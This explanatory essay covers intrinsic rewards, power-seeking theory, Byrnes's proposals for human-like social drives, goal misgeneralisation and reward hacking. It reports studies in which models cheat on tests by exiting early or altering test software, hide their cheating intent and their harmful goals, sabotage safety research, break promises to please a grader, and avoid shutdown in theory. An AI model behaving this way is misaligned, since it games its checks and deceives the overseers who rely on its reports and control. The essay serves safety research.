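Users' edits and complaints reach an agent only while somebody is using it. An agent that works alone most of the time can still have a reward at every step if it generates one itself. Researchers call this an intrinsic reward, and they usually add it to the external reward for the task:

total reward = external reward + β × intrinsic reward

The number β sets how much the intrinsic part counts.

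An agent can't learn from a reward it has never received. Suppose a robot has to make 20 correct moves in a row to reach its dock, with four moves to choose from each time. If it moves at random, it succeeds about once in a trillion attempts, and every other attempt earns no reward. Adding a small reward for each new part of the house it sees gives it something to learn from within minutes.

Intrinsic rewards help with sparse reward but not with sparse human feedback. The robot calculates them from its own observations and predictions, without using its owner's feelings about the vase. An intrinsic reward is an extra goal that designers choose without knowing what this owner wants, and it can compete with the goal she gave the robot.

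### Four kinds of intrinsic reward

The simplest form of curiosity rewards prediction error. The agent predicts what it will observe next and earns more the more wrong it is:

reward = ‖ predicted observation − actual observation ‖²

A second kind rewards novelty. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, a common choice is:

reward = 1 / √N(s)

Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so Marc Bellemare and colleagues (2016) replaced the count with an estimate of how familiar a screen looks. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for its rare rewards, their agent explored 15 rooms with the bonus and two without it.

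The third kind rewards learning progress, which is how much the agent's predictions have improved:

reward = earlier prediction error − current prediction error

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues (2007) rewarded a robot dog for improving its predictions as it played on a mat with toys to bite and bash. The robot moved on from activities it had mastered to ones where its predictions were still getting better.

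Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much the agent's actions can affect what it later observes. It is the capacity of a channel, like the one that limited the owner's yes-or-no answers, except that here the agent's next n actions are the message and the resulting state is what arrives:

empowerment(s) = max I(next n actions; state after n steps | s)

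I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the later state reveals about the actions, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A robot that can stay put or move in four directions has an empowerment of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, over one step. At the end of a corridor, where it can only stay or back out, it has 1 bit, and if it is stuck, it has 0. Tobias Jung, Polani and Peter Stone (2011) showed that this motive alone can make a simulated pendulum swing up and balance, because empowerment is high when the pendulum is upright and can fall either way.

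The four rewards treat television static and the vase differently:

| Intrinsic reward | Watching static | Breaking a vase for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | High for as long as the robot watches | High if the robot didn't expect it |
| Novelty | High if each frame counts as a new state | High, because the shards are new |
| Learning progress | Falls to zero, because static can't be learned | Positive if the robot gets better at predicting breakages |
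| Empowerment | Zero, if the robot can't affect the static | Slightly negative if the robot could have moved the vase around |

Three of the four built-in motives can reward the robot for breaking the vase, at least once. Empowerment slightly discourages breaking it, but only because the robot can do more with an intact vase than with a broken one.

### What curious agents did

Deepak Pathak and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. with no reward except prediction error, and it learned to cross more than 30% of the first level. The agent predicted only features that helped it work out which action it had just taken, rather than the whole screen, so it could ignore things it didn't influence, such as leaves moving in the wind.

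Yuri Burda and colleagues (2018) then tried curiosity in 54 environments, again without external reward, and the agents often scored well. Dying sends an agent back to the start of the game, which it has seen many times and where it earns almost no curiosity bonus, so the agents learned to stay alive. Game designers also tend to reward progress with new places to see. Curiosity therefore worked partly because the designers had already built their idea of progress into the games.

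The same researchers built a maze with a reward at the end and put a television in it. The agent had an extra action that changed the channel to a random picture. It couldn't predict the next picture, so its prediction error stayed high and it learned to reach the end of the maze far more slowly, though some runs eventually got there. Counting only prediction errors about things the agent influences doesn't prevent this, because the agent changes the channel itself.

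Burda and colleagues also developed a bonus called random network distillation. A fixed neural network with random weights converts each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The bonus is the second network's prediction error, which is largest on unfamiliar screens. It raised the average score in Montezuma's Revenge from 2,497 to 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. But Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues (2020) found that bonuses that help in that game often do no better than occasional random moves across other Atari games.

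### Distraction and danger

A bonus can displace a task. Suppose an episode lasts up to 100 steps, and finishing the task gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If watching noise gives a bonus b on every step, watching for the whole episode gives 100b, which is more than 1 whenever b is above 0.01. At b = 0.02, an agent that maximizes its total reward collects 2 by watching the noise and never finishes the task.

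A smaller bonus doesn't remove the problem completely. If the task takes ten steps, the agent can watch for 90 steps and still finish, for a total reward of 1 + 90b. Without discounting, even a tiny bonus rewards the agent for delaying the task until the last moment. A designer who doesn't know how long an agent might watch can't choose a safe b in advance.

Harm during exploration is a separate risk, because the agent can cause it even if the bonus later fades. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with random network distillation collected the points they knew how to get, then kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that agents rarely survive long in such places, so they see them rarely and the places stay novel. A game agent that loses a life can start again, but a household robot can do real damage. The same kind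 of bonus could reward it for pulling over a bookcase, which is rare because everyone in the house avoids doing it.

### Power as a means and as a reward

Many goals are easier to reach with more options, so an agent might seek influence even if nobody rewards it for influence. Alexander Turner, who also worked on the attainable utility penalty, proved a version of this with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah and others in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define the power of a state as the average return that an agent could get from there, over many possible reward functions R:

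POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the return of the best policy for R, starting in s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front keeps the result on the same scale as a one-step reward.

Suppose a robot is in a hallway with two doors. If it goes through the left door, somebody switches it off for good. The right door leads to a landing with three rooms, and the robot can settle in any of them. If the reward for each final place is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 0.5, the average of one such number. The landing has a power of 0.75, the average of the largest of three such numbers.

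The theorem does not depend on those random numbers. If we assign any four different rewards to the four final places in every possible order, the largest is behind the right-hand door in three quarters of the orders, and a robot that cares only about where it settles takes that door in those cases. More generally, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then for any reward function, at least half of its shuffled versions make the first action at least as good as the second.

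The proof assumes finitely many states, an agent that fully observes the state, and a policy that is exactly optimal for its reward. The results about avoiding shutdown also assume the agent cares mainly about the long run. Critics have mostly accepted the mathematics but questioned what it predicts. Developers don't draw reward functions at random, and training doesn't produce optimal policies. Turner himself has since warned against reading the theorem as a forecast about trained systems. Dmitri Gallow (2024) argues that random goals would bias an agent's choices somewhat, for instance towards keeping options open, but not enough to make a takeover likely. Christian Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but notes that one often can't rank options by power without knowing the agent's goals. He thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a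 good chance of near-absolute power.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) partly answered the objection about training. They considered the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, instead of all possible goals, and showed that under simplifying assumptions the agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument applies only if the agent has learned a goal.

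Rewarding empowerment directly is riskier than the theorem suggests, because the agent then seeks options for their own sake. A robot whose goal is to dock in the study enters it and stays there, giving up the other two rooms because it has no more use for them. Suppose a robot with an empowerment reward can also wait on the landing. From there it can reach four places in one step, the landing itself and the three rooms, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, which is more than it would have in any of the rooms. It therefore stays on the landing and never docks, unless it can find a way to open more doors. It also observes people, so it would gain empowerment from being able to make its owner do any of several things on cue.

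### Bonuses that leave the task alone

Potential-based shaping adds γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is a state's potential. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this never changes which policies are best, which is why it is useful here and why, as noted earlier, watching people can't reveal it. They also showed that no other kind of bonus on transitions between states is safe in every environment. Their proof explained why a simulated cyclist rode in circles when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded it for riding towards a goal without penalizing it for riding away. A potential-based bonus would have prevented this by making the loss from riding away exactly cancel the gain from riding back.

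Curiosity bonuses depend on the agent's history, so the potential must depend on it too. If the potential is the total bonus so far, an agent that watches noise for a bonus of 0.02 a step collects 2 over the episode and loses 2 at the end. It nets 0 from watching, less than the 1 it would get for finishing the task. Grant Forbes and colleagues (2024) converted intrinsic rewards into potential-based form in a similar way, which stopped agents in small grid worlds from settling on the distraction.

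The guarantee covers only the best policy at the end of training. It doesn't stop a robot from breaking the vase during training, and if the reward function had no term for the vase before, it still has none.

A bonus that decays with repeated visits handles some kinds of noise better than others. Suppose the nth visit to a state gives a bonus of 0.02/√n. If the agent treats everything on the television as the same state, a hundred steps in front of it give a total bonus of about 0.37, which is less than the task reward. If the agent counts every frame of static as a new state, the total is still 2.

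Eric Chen and colleagues (2022) used a constraint to control the curiosity bonus. Their method compares the curious agent with one trained only on the external reward, and reduces the bonus when curiosity is lowering the task score. They tested it on 61 Atari games, where a fixed bonus tends to help in the hard games and hurt in the easy ones.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, apply a similar idea to language models that act in simulated environments, for example by shopping on a test website. Such an agent usually learns only at the end whether it succeeded, so it can't tell a hopeless failure from one that nearly worked. After each attempt, the model therefore estimates the share of subtasks it completed, φ, and earns:

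intrinsic reward = max(φ − Φ, 0)

Here Φ is the best average success rate the agent has reached on this task so far. If that rate is 25% and the agent judges a failed attempt 60% complete, it gets a bonus of 0.35. Once the rate reaches 80%, the same attempt gets no bonus. The bonus shrinks as the agent improves, so it can't reward endless wandering.

The method also saves written lessons from each attempt to use later. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it beat standard reinforcement learning by 18.3% on text-based household tasks, 15.4% on shopping and 27.1% on the puzzle game Sokoban. However, the agent scores its own attempts. In one version, Zhang and colleagues train the model to predict correctly whether it succeeded, but they don't check the score φ this way. They prove that the bonus favors useful exploration among policies with equal task reward, which leaves open whether it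 could favor a policy with slightly less reward.

### Empowering the person instead

An assistant could also earn reward for increasing its user's empowerment instead of its own. This seems well suited to sparse feedback, because the assistant only has to know how to keep more outcomes within the user's reach, not which of them she wants. Yuqing Du and colleagues (2020) used this approach to help people steer a simulated lunar lander, and Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) made it practical in larger simulations, including a cooperative cooking game.

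Evan Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant this way from existing text, without asking anyone for ratings. The assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make, which probably explains why it did well in a study with 18 people. Participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31% more often.

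The approach can fail when more than one person is involved. Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2025) built grid worlds with two people and found that an assistant which maximizes one person's empowerment can greatly reduce the other's influence and reward. Maximizing their joint empowerment reduced this harm, but the person the assistant had been helping then did worse.

Even one person doesn't always want more options. An owner who gives her piano away can do less at home, so a robot built only to protect her options has a reason to talk her out of it. The vase is hardly any safer with this robot. If it breaks, she can no longer put flowers in it, but the robot might count that as a tiny loss compared with a clear path across the room.

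### Language models that reward their own confidence

In 2025, several groups trained language models on rewards that came from the models' own answers. Yuxin Zuo and colleagues had a model answer each question many times and gave a reward of 1 to every answer that matched the most common one. This training used no solutions, yet it more than doubled a small Qwen model's score on a hard American mathematics contest. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues rewarded "self-certainty", which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next word are from treating all words as equally likely. Training on this reward did about as well on mathematics as training with correct answers, and transferred better to programming.

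Training a model towards its own most common answer can raise its accuracy without adding any information about what is correct. Suppose the model gets one question right 60% of the time. The correct answer is its most common one, so training pushes its accuracy towards 100%. On a second question it is right 30% of the time but gives the same wrong answer 45% of the time, so training pushes its accuracy towards 0%. If training reaches those limits, average accuracy rises from 45% to 50%, and the model is as certain of its wrong answer as of its right one.

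Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen mathematics model with various rewards and measured its gain on a standard test. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding agreement with the majority answer raised it by 27.1, and assigning rewards at random raised it by 21.4. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Much of the gain in the Qwen model therefore came from bringing out skills it already had.

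Training for longer can destroy the gains. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on majority votes improved at first and then collapsed suddenly, because they had learned to give the same answer to every question, which guarantees that the votes agree. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall across different internal rewards and explains that all of them make the model more confident in answers it already favors. This works if the answers the model is confident in tend to be right. A robot trained this way would become very confident in its first guess about what its owner wants, whether or not that guess was right.

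### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Steven Byrnes, who criticized the plan to build rewards from measurements, wants to find out how human social drives work and use them as a starting point for an agent's reward function. One reason to start there is that people sometimes keep promises that nobody will check. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, his short case for the project, he complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be.

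Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the outside world, including what the agent visibly does. Nearly every reward in this field is behaviorist. In *Reward Function Design*, he argues that behaviorist rewards all eventually teach concealment, because a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. For example, suppose a lie adds 1 to the agent's reward and getting caught subtracts 10. If people catch a fifth of its lies, each lie lowers its reward by 1 on average. If it learns to lie well enough that they catch only one in twenty, each lie raises its reward by 0.5 on average, so the same reward function now trains it to lie. He thinks the argument also applies to language models if their ability comes to depend overwhelmingly on reinforcement learning instead of human text.

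A reward could instead depend on what the agent is thinking. A curiosity reward already does, since it uses the agent's predictions. But Byrnes remarks in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that a curiosity drive makes misalignment worse. He considers rewards that depend on thoughts necessary but not sufficient.

He illustrates the idea by imagining that a supernatural being called Omega offers him a button. Pressing it would destroy a planet of happy aliens and give his wife a small bubble tea. The planet is too far away for anyone ever to find out. He wouldn't press the button. The thought of the aliens suffering immediately feels bad to him, so keeping the act secret wouldn't spare him that feeling.

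Byrnes's account of how the brain does this has three parts, which he presents as a hypothesis:

1. Simple innate detectors respond to faces, voices and touch.
2. While they respond, the brain trains a second detector to recognize from a person's thoughts that someone else is involved.
3. When nobody is around, the training stops but the second detector keeps working, so merely thinking about someone's pain can produce a negative reward.

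Without the pause in step 3, training would continue in an empty room. The brain would learn that thinking of a person usually isn't followed by seeing one, and the detector would stop responding. Fear of spiders would fail in the same way, since closing one's eyes would make a nearby spider seem harmless. In the living room, a robot with a working version of this drive would get a negative reward as soon as it pictured its owner finding the vase broken, before it had touched anything.

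### Sympathy, approval and pride

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, posted in July 2026, Byrnes considers what would happen if developers built two such drives into a powerful agent. Sympathy Reward is positive when the agent thinks that someone it regards as a friend feels good, and negative when it thinks they feel bad. Approval Reward is similar, but applies when the other person is thinking about the agent. Byrnes would leave out the matching drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

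Neither drive is safe alone. An agent that only wants people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip, and one that only wants admiration might brainwash people into admiring it. Byrnes hopes that the drive for approval will also produce pride, as it does in people whose self-image leads them to behave well when nobody is watching. Pride concerns what the agent is doing now, so it could restrain a plan that sympathy alone would favor. He argues that there must be some strength of Sympathy Reward between the point where it has no effect and the point where it overwhelms everything else, but admits that nobody knows what it is.

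Byrnes sees two ways a person can come to take pride in a virtue. A man might become a proud wine connoisseur because people he admires love wine, or because he loves it himself and so comes to admire others who do. Byrnes distrusts the first route for machines because an agent that wants one person's approval can earn it by seeming honest, and he expects the agent to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. He prefers to start from an innate dislike of confusion, which he thinks could grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth.

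The result would be what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an AI that works out how people could protect themselves from dangerous AI and tells them, even if they don't want to hear it. This is his favorite plan, though he also says "I hate it and expect it to fail". He assumes a bleak situation in which someone has already built a very powerful agent and others are at most a year or two behind.

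Developers would also have to find out which of the agent's internal concepts correspond to human feelings. Byrnes leans towards letting the agent learn those concepts by watching people and having developers then search its network for them, though he has no full model of human emotions to guide the search. Choosing whose approval the agent wants looks easier to him, because software can already recognize particular people on video.

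### Shaping desires too much or too little

Even with a good reward function, developers must decide how long it should keep changing what the agent wants. If training never stops, the agent's desires fit the reward function ever more closely, including its mistakes, and the agent may eventually force people to give it good feedback. If training stops early, the agent keeps reactions that made sense in the environment where it learned them. For example, a robot that has learned to dread broken china may feel nothing about deleting its owner's photographs if it first gets access to them after its desires have stopped changing. Byrnes calls these two errors over-sculpting and under-sculpting.

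Until recently, he thought that pausing some of the updates helped make people kind. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* corrects this. He now says that pausing alone leads to things like phobias and risk aversion, and that kindness depends on pointing the reward at the right thing, such as the belief that the aliens are happy. He used to reject each side of the dilemma in turn without settling on either. He now leans towards letting the updates continue, as they do in people, and hopes that an agent with good values will use its foresight to protect those values.

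### Objections to copying human drives

An agent might learn to hide its thoughts as well as its actions. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalized a language model when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. After enough training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down the intention. Similarly, Byrnes himself observes that people constantly decide, without noticing, whether to empathize with someone or shut them out, partly according to which feels better. In February 2026, he published a defense of using a view into a model's internals as part of its training, but he called the defense "highly contingent" in the title.

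The drives may also depend on agents having roughly equal power. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught, and an agent far cleverer than everyone around it would never need to worry about that. He responds that he worries about lying even to people who wouldn't mind, and hardly worries about annoying people when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he cares mainly about being honest, and that pride in being honest can survive a large imbalance of power, but only in the right setup. His introspection is weak evidence for that, especially since people with unchecked power often behave badly.

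An agent with built-in sympathy also needs a boundary on what it sympathizes with. It may care about people no more than people care about bacteria if its person detector responds too rarely, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if the detector responds too often.

One commenter argued instead for making an agent very averse to risk, an idea from William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Such an agent would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. Byrnes replied with a case where people need advice on stopping someone else's dangerous AI. The agent can rebel, with an even chance of success, give pleasing but useless advice and collect $500 before disaster strikes, or give honest advice, which people may not follow. The more it prefers the certain $500 to rebellion, the more it also prefers pleasing advice to honest advice. Unless honest advice works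 more than half the time, rebelling is a better choice for the agent than being honest. The commenter thinks honest work would almost certainly limit the damage, so much of their disagreement is about how hard the problem is.

Another commenter, on *Reward Function Design*, favors a "corrigibility transformation", which changes an agent's goal so that the agent stays useful but lets people shut it down. The method isn't based on human drives, but it works only if the agent actually optimizes its reward and reasons about its choices in a particular way.

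It is also uncertain whether the human brain is a good model. Byrnes treats it as a reinforcement learner with innate rewards, but concedes that neuroscientists dispute this. He says people learn to drive in about a week with minimal instruction. A reader pointed out that new drivers already have years of experience with the world and use roads that others redesigned for human drivers over a century. Similarly, human kindness may depend as much on upbringing and institutions as on a reward function. Byrnes accepts that the same drives could lead to different behavior in a machine.

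In *My AGI safety research* (December 4, 2026), Byrnes wrote that the threat he works on has been the same since 2019. He still expects someone to discover the learning algorithm behind human intelligence, which he thinks is different from language models and more powerful. In July he had described his plan as "very very far short" of what developers would need. As a next step, he proposed studying why people differ so much in personality, and whether differences in the strength of their innate drives explain it. If some people care about the truth and others only about looking good, he wants to know which drive strengths to copy.

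## What agents trained mostly on environmental reward come to pursue

The social drives that Byrnes describes are still theoretical, but developers have trained many agents on rewards from games, unit tests and other automatic checks. Researchers have studied what some of these agents pursue when their situation changes or when cheating would score as well as honest work.

If such an agent misbehaves, scoring the misbehavior with the original reward function helps to tell reward hacking, which scores high, from goal misgeneralisation, which scores low. A robot that gets a high score by vacuuming up the same dust twice has a faulty reward function. If it instead gets a low score because it still heads for the window after its owner has moved the dock from beside the window, it has learned the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues,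 2021) drew this distinction and presented the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep neural network agents.

### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random reachable places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

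The agent learned the wrong goal here even though the reward was correct. "Collect the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favor either goal. The same ambiguity arises when researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a person's goal. In CoinRun, the agent's own training determined which goal it learned, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that training tends to produce whichever goal is easiest to learn.

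An agent that misses a coin might be confused rather than pursuing the wrong goal. The difference matters because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do far more damage than a confused one. One proposed test compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be under a policy that has no goal. In a small grid world, one policy walked to where its goal had been during training, and the test put the probability that it was pursuing a goal at 99.99%. Another policy had memorized a single route and got stuck when its starting point moved, and the test put its probability at 7%.

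The CoinRun agent's value function had learned yet another goal. It gave high values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there, moving away from the spot the value function rated highest. A designer who had inspected the value function to find the agent's goal would have predicted its behavior incorrectly.

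An agent can also come to pursue a means to reward as a goal in itself. In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. Later, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

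More varied training largely fixed the problem in CoinRun. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably, and further variation helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. Mazes required more variation. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept using location as a guide until its training spread the cheese over quite a large area.

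The 2% figure is encouraging for anyone with little time. The owner of the household robot could move the dock on one trip in fifty. But she can vary only what she thinks of, so she would first have to suspect that the robot was learning about windows. Sometimes designers haven't decided what they want. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and nothing in the training showed whether the color or the shape mattered. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

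*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, tried to do without the extra rewards. Its agent kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without receiving any reward information there, and learned to go for the coin. The agent could learn from those levels only that the coin and the end of the level are separate, so the choice between them must have come from the learning algorithm. The result is therefore consistent with the rule that facts about an environment can't settle what to value.

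### Training language models on answers a program can check

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models. Developers train them with a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which repeats three steps:

1. The model gets a task that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a coding problem with unit tests. It writes several attempts, each with its own reasoning.
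2. The program gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. Training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and attempts that scored below it less likely.

People choose the tasks and write the tests that score them, but nobody has to read the attempts. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at a hard coding problem and one of them passes. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.1, so training reinforces the successful attempt with a weight of 0.9 and discourages each of the others with a weight of 0.1. If the successful attempt passed by ending the program before any tests ran, training reinforces it by the same amount. Even if a trick like this appears only once in a thousand attempts and never becomes more common, a run with a million attempts will reward it about a thousand times.

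When the reward check is sound, training on environmental reward can teach a model a lot with very little information from people. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) had small models play Sokoban without telling them the rules. A model earned 1 for solving a puzzle and 0 otherwise. With ordinary training, an open model from Alibaba averaged a reward of 0.06. It reached 0.87 when it also wrote a reflection on each failure, tried again, and learned to produce its successful second attempts on the first try. These scores measure skill. The researchers wanted only a solved puzzle, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would miss wishes they hadn't stated.

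Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, took people out of the choice of tasks as well. A single language model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes coding puzzles, most of which consist of a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. As solver, the model has to work out the program, the input or the output from the other parts, and Python checks its answer. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on p, the share of attempts at the puzzle that succeed:

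proposer's reward = 1 − p, or 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1

A puzzle that the solver always or never solves gets no reward, while one that it solves once in eight attempts gets 0.875. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to puzzles it rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as favoring moderate difficulty.

Training on these puzzles also made models better at mathematics. A coding model with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 15.2 percentage points across mathematics tests, while comparable models trained on expert-made coding tasks gained 0.65. Larger models improved more. The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, because the models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text.

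The paper also reports a safety concern, which it calls the "uh-oh moment". A version based on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, occasionally wrote disturbing things in its reasoning. In the published example, it was designing a puzzle and wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The aim of outsmarting others fits the proposer's reward, which is higher for puzzles that the solver usually fails. The contempt for humans wasn't rewarded, and may have come from stories about machines in the model's original training text. Zhao and colleagues present the example as a reason for safety research rather than as evidence of a hidden goal. That seems right, because their benchmarks didn't test what the model would pursue outside its puzzles.

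### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran such tests on a model that had learned to cheat, and published the results in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* in November 2025.

The researchers began with a model trained only on text and told it about several ways to cheat on coding tasks, either by training it on invented documents that described the tricks or by describing them in the prompt. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable. One trick was to end the program early with a code that the checker takes to mean success. Another was to return an object that counts as equal to anything the tests compare it with. A third was to alter the testing software so that it reported failures as passes.

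The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. They were surprised that its scores on all their misalignment evaluations rose sharply at the same point in training, although the tasks had rewarded only passing tests. When they asked the model about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning in which it hid harmful goals behind a harmless answer. In one, it reasoned that its real goal was to hack into Anthropic's servers, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful. It also cooperated with people who had malicious aims. When it worked as a coding agent on the software for the researchers' own study, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, for example by writing a weak detector of reward hacking.

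They tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|
| Prevent the cheating | The wider misbehavior did not develop |
| Safety training on ordinary chat conversations | The model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when working as an agent |
| Safety training on a wider variety of situations | The model behaved well as an agent too |
| Tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable | It cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehavior fell by 75% to 90% |

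Safety training on chat conversations hid the problem without fixing it, so a developer who then tested the model in chat would have concluded that it was fixed. The cause resembles that of the CoinRun failure, since "behave well" and "behave well in conversations" earn the same reward if every training example is a conversation.

The last remedy, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, is a single line in the model's instructions that gives it permission to cheat. This makes the model more trustworthy. The researchers' explanation is that the model has learned from human text which kinds of behavior go together. People who secretly cheat are also more likely to lie and undermine their colleagues, so rewarding a model for forbidden cheating makes it more like those people in other ways. Cheating with permission doesn't have the same associations. The experiment supports this explanation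 well, because the reward and the cheating stayed the same while the instruction changed.

Both the reward and the learned goal were wrong in this case. The checks rewarded programs that didn't work, which is ordinary reward hacking. But the model had never been rewarded for sabotaging safety research, so no one could have predicted the sabotage from even a perfect record of its rewards. Inoculation prompting reduced the sabotage but not the reward hacking.

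The researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks would work, so the rates are not estimates of what happens in normal training. A developer who catches the cheating early may never see the other effects. The experiment is still worrying for agents that learn mostly from environmental reward, because it shows a flaw in an automatic check can affect unrelated behavior.

### When a model works for its grader

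A model that cheats on tests may have learned a few tricks, or it may have learned a more general tendency to work out what the checker rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this general tendency reward-seeking. It defines the term as the degree to which a model bases its behavior on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is the automated process that scores it. A model can earn plenty of reward without this tendency, as the CoinRun agent did, presumably with no concept of reward at all.

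Reward-seeking is hard to detect. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that works for the grader behaves exactly like one that works for the developers. The researchers could describe a grader with unusual tastes in the prompt, but a capable model may recognize this as a test and do what it thinks the testers want to see. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in one of their examples. They therefore changed the models' beliefs by further training:

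1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in a fictional world. In one set, the grader prefers a certain behavior, f. In the other, the developer prefers the opposite.
2. The researchers train a copy of the model on both sets. They train a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are the other way round.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they do f:

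   gap = rate of f when only the grader wants it − rate of f when only the developer wants it

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the developer's. The documents describe what the grader and the developer prefer but not what AI models do, so imitation can't explain the result. The two preferences also need to conflict. A model that had read only that graders like a certain style might adopt it because it assumed that users like it too.

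Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. For a model trained to please graders, the gap between grader and users on a question of coding style was 81 percentage points. The method usually identified the right party, but it did less well with a model trained to please users, which appeared to favor the grader slightly in three of the four sets of tests.

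They then measured four snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that aimed only to improve ability and included no safety training. On style questions, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the snapshots increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on. When the documents instead described conflicting preferences between users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

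In an honesty test, the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

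A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern. Before it read any documents, the late snapshot already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, which suggests that it assumed graders reward finished tasks. The 9% rate is somewhat reassuring, because the model was honest when it thought honesty scored well. But a model that is honest only to score well has no reason to stay honest once it thinks nobody is scoring it.

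The researchers also found that the tendency grew stronger in two open models that others had trained to hack their rewards. On one question of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Reward-seeking can develop even if the reward is right, which makes it harder to fix than the CoinRun failure. A designer can move the coin away from the end of the level, but nobody can construct a training example in which pleasing the grader gets less reward than doing what the developers want, because the grader determines every reward. Making the grader more accurate causes the two goals to agree more often in training, so they become even harder to tell apart.

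Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompts nor the model's output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and reduced its training reward, so the model must have been using that representation to earn some of the reward.

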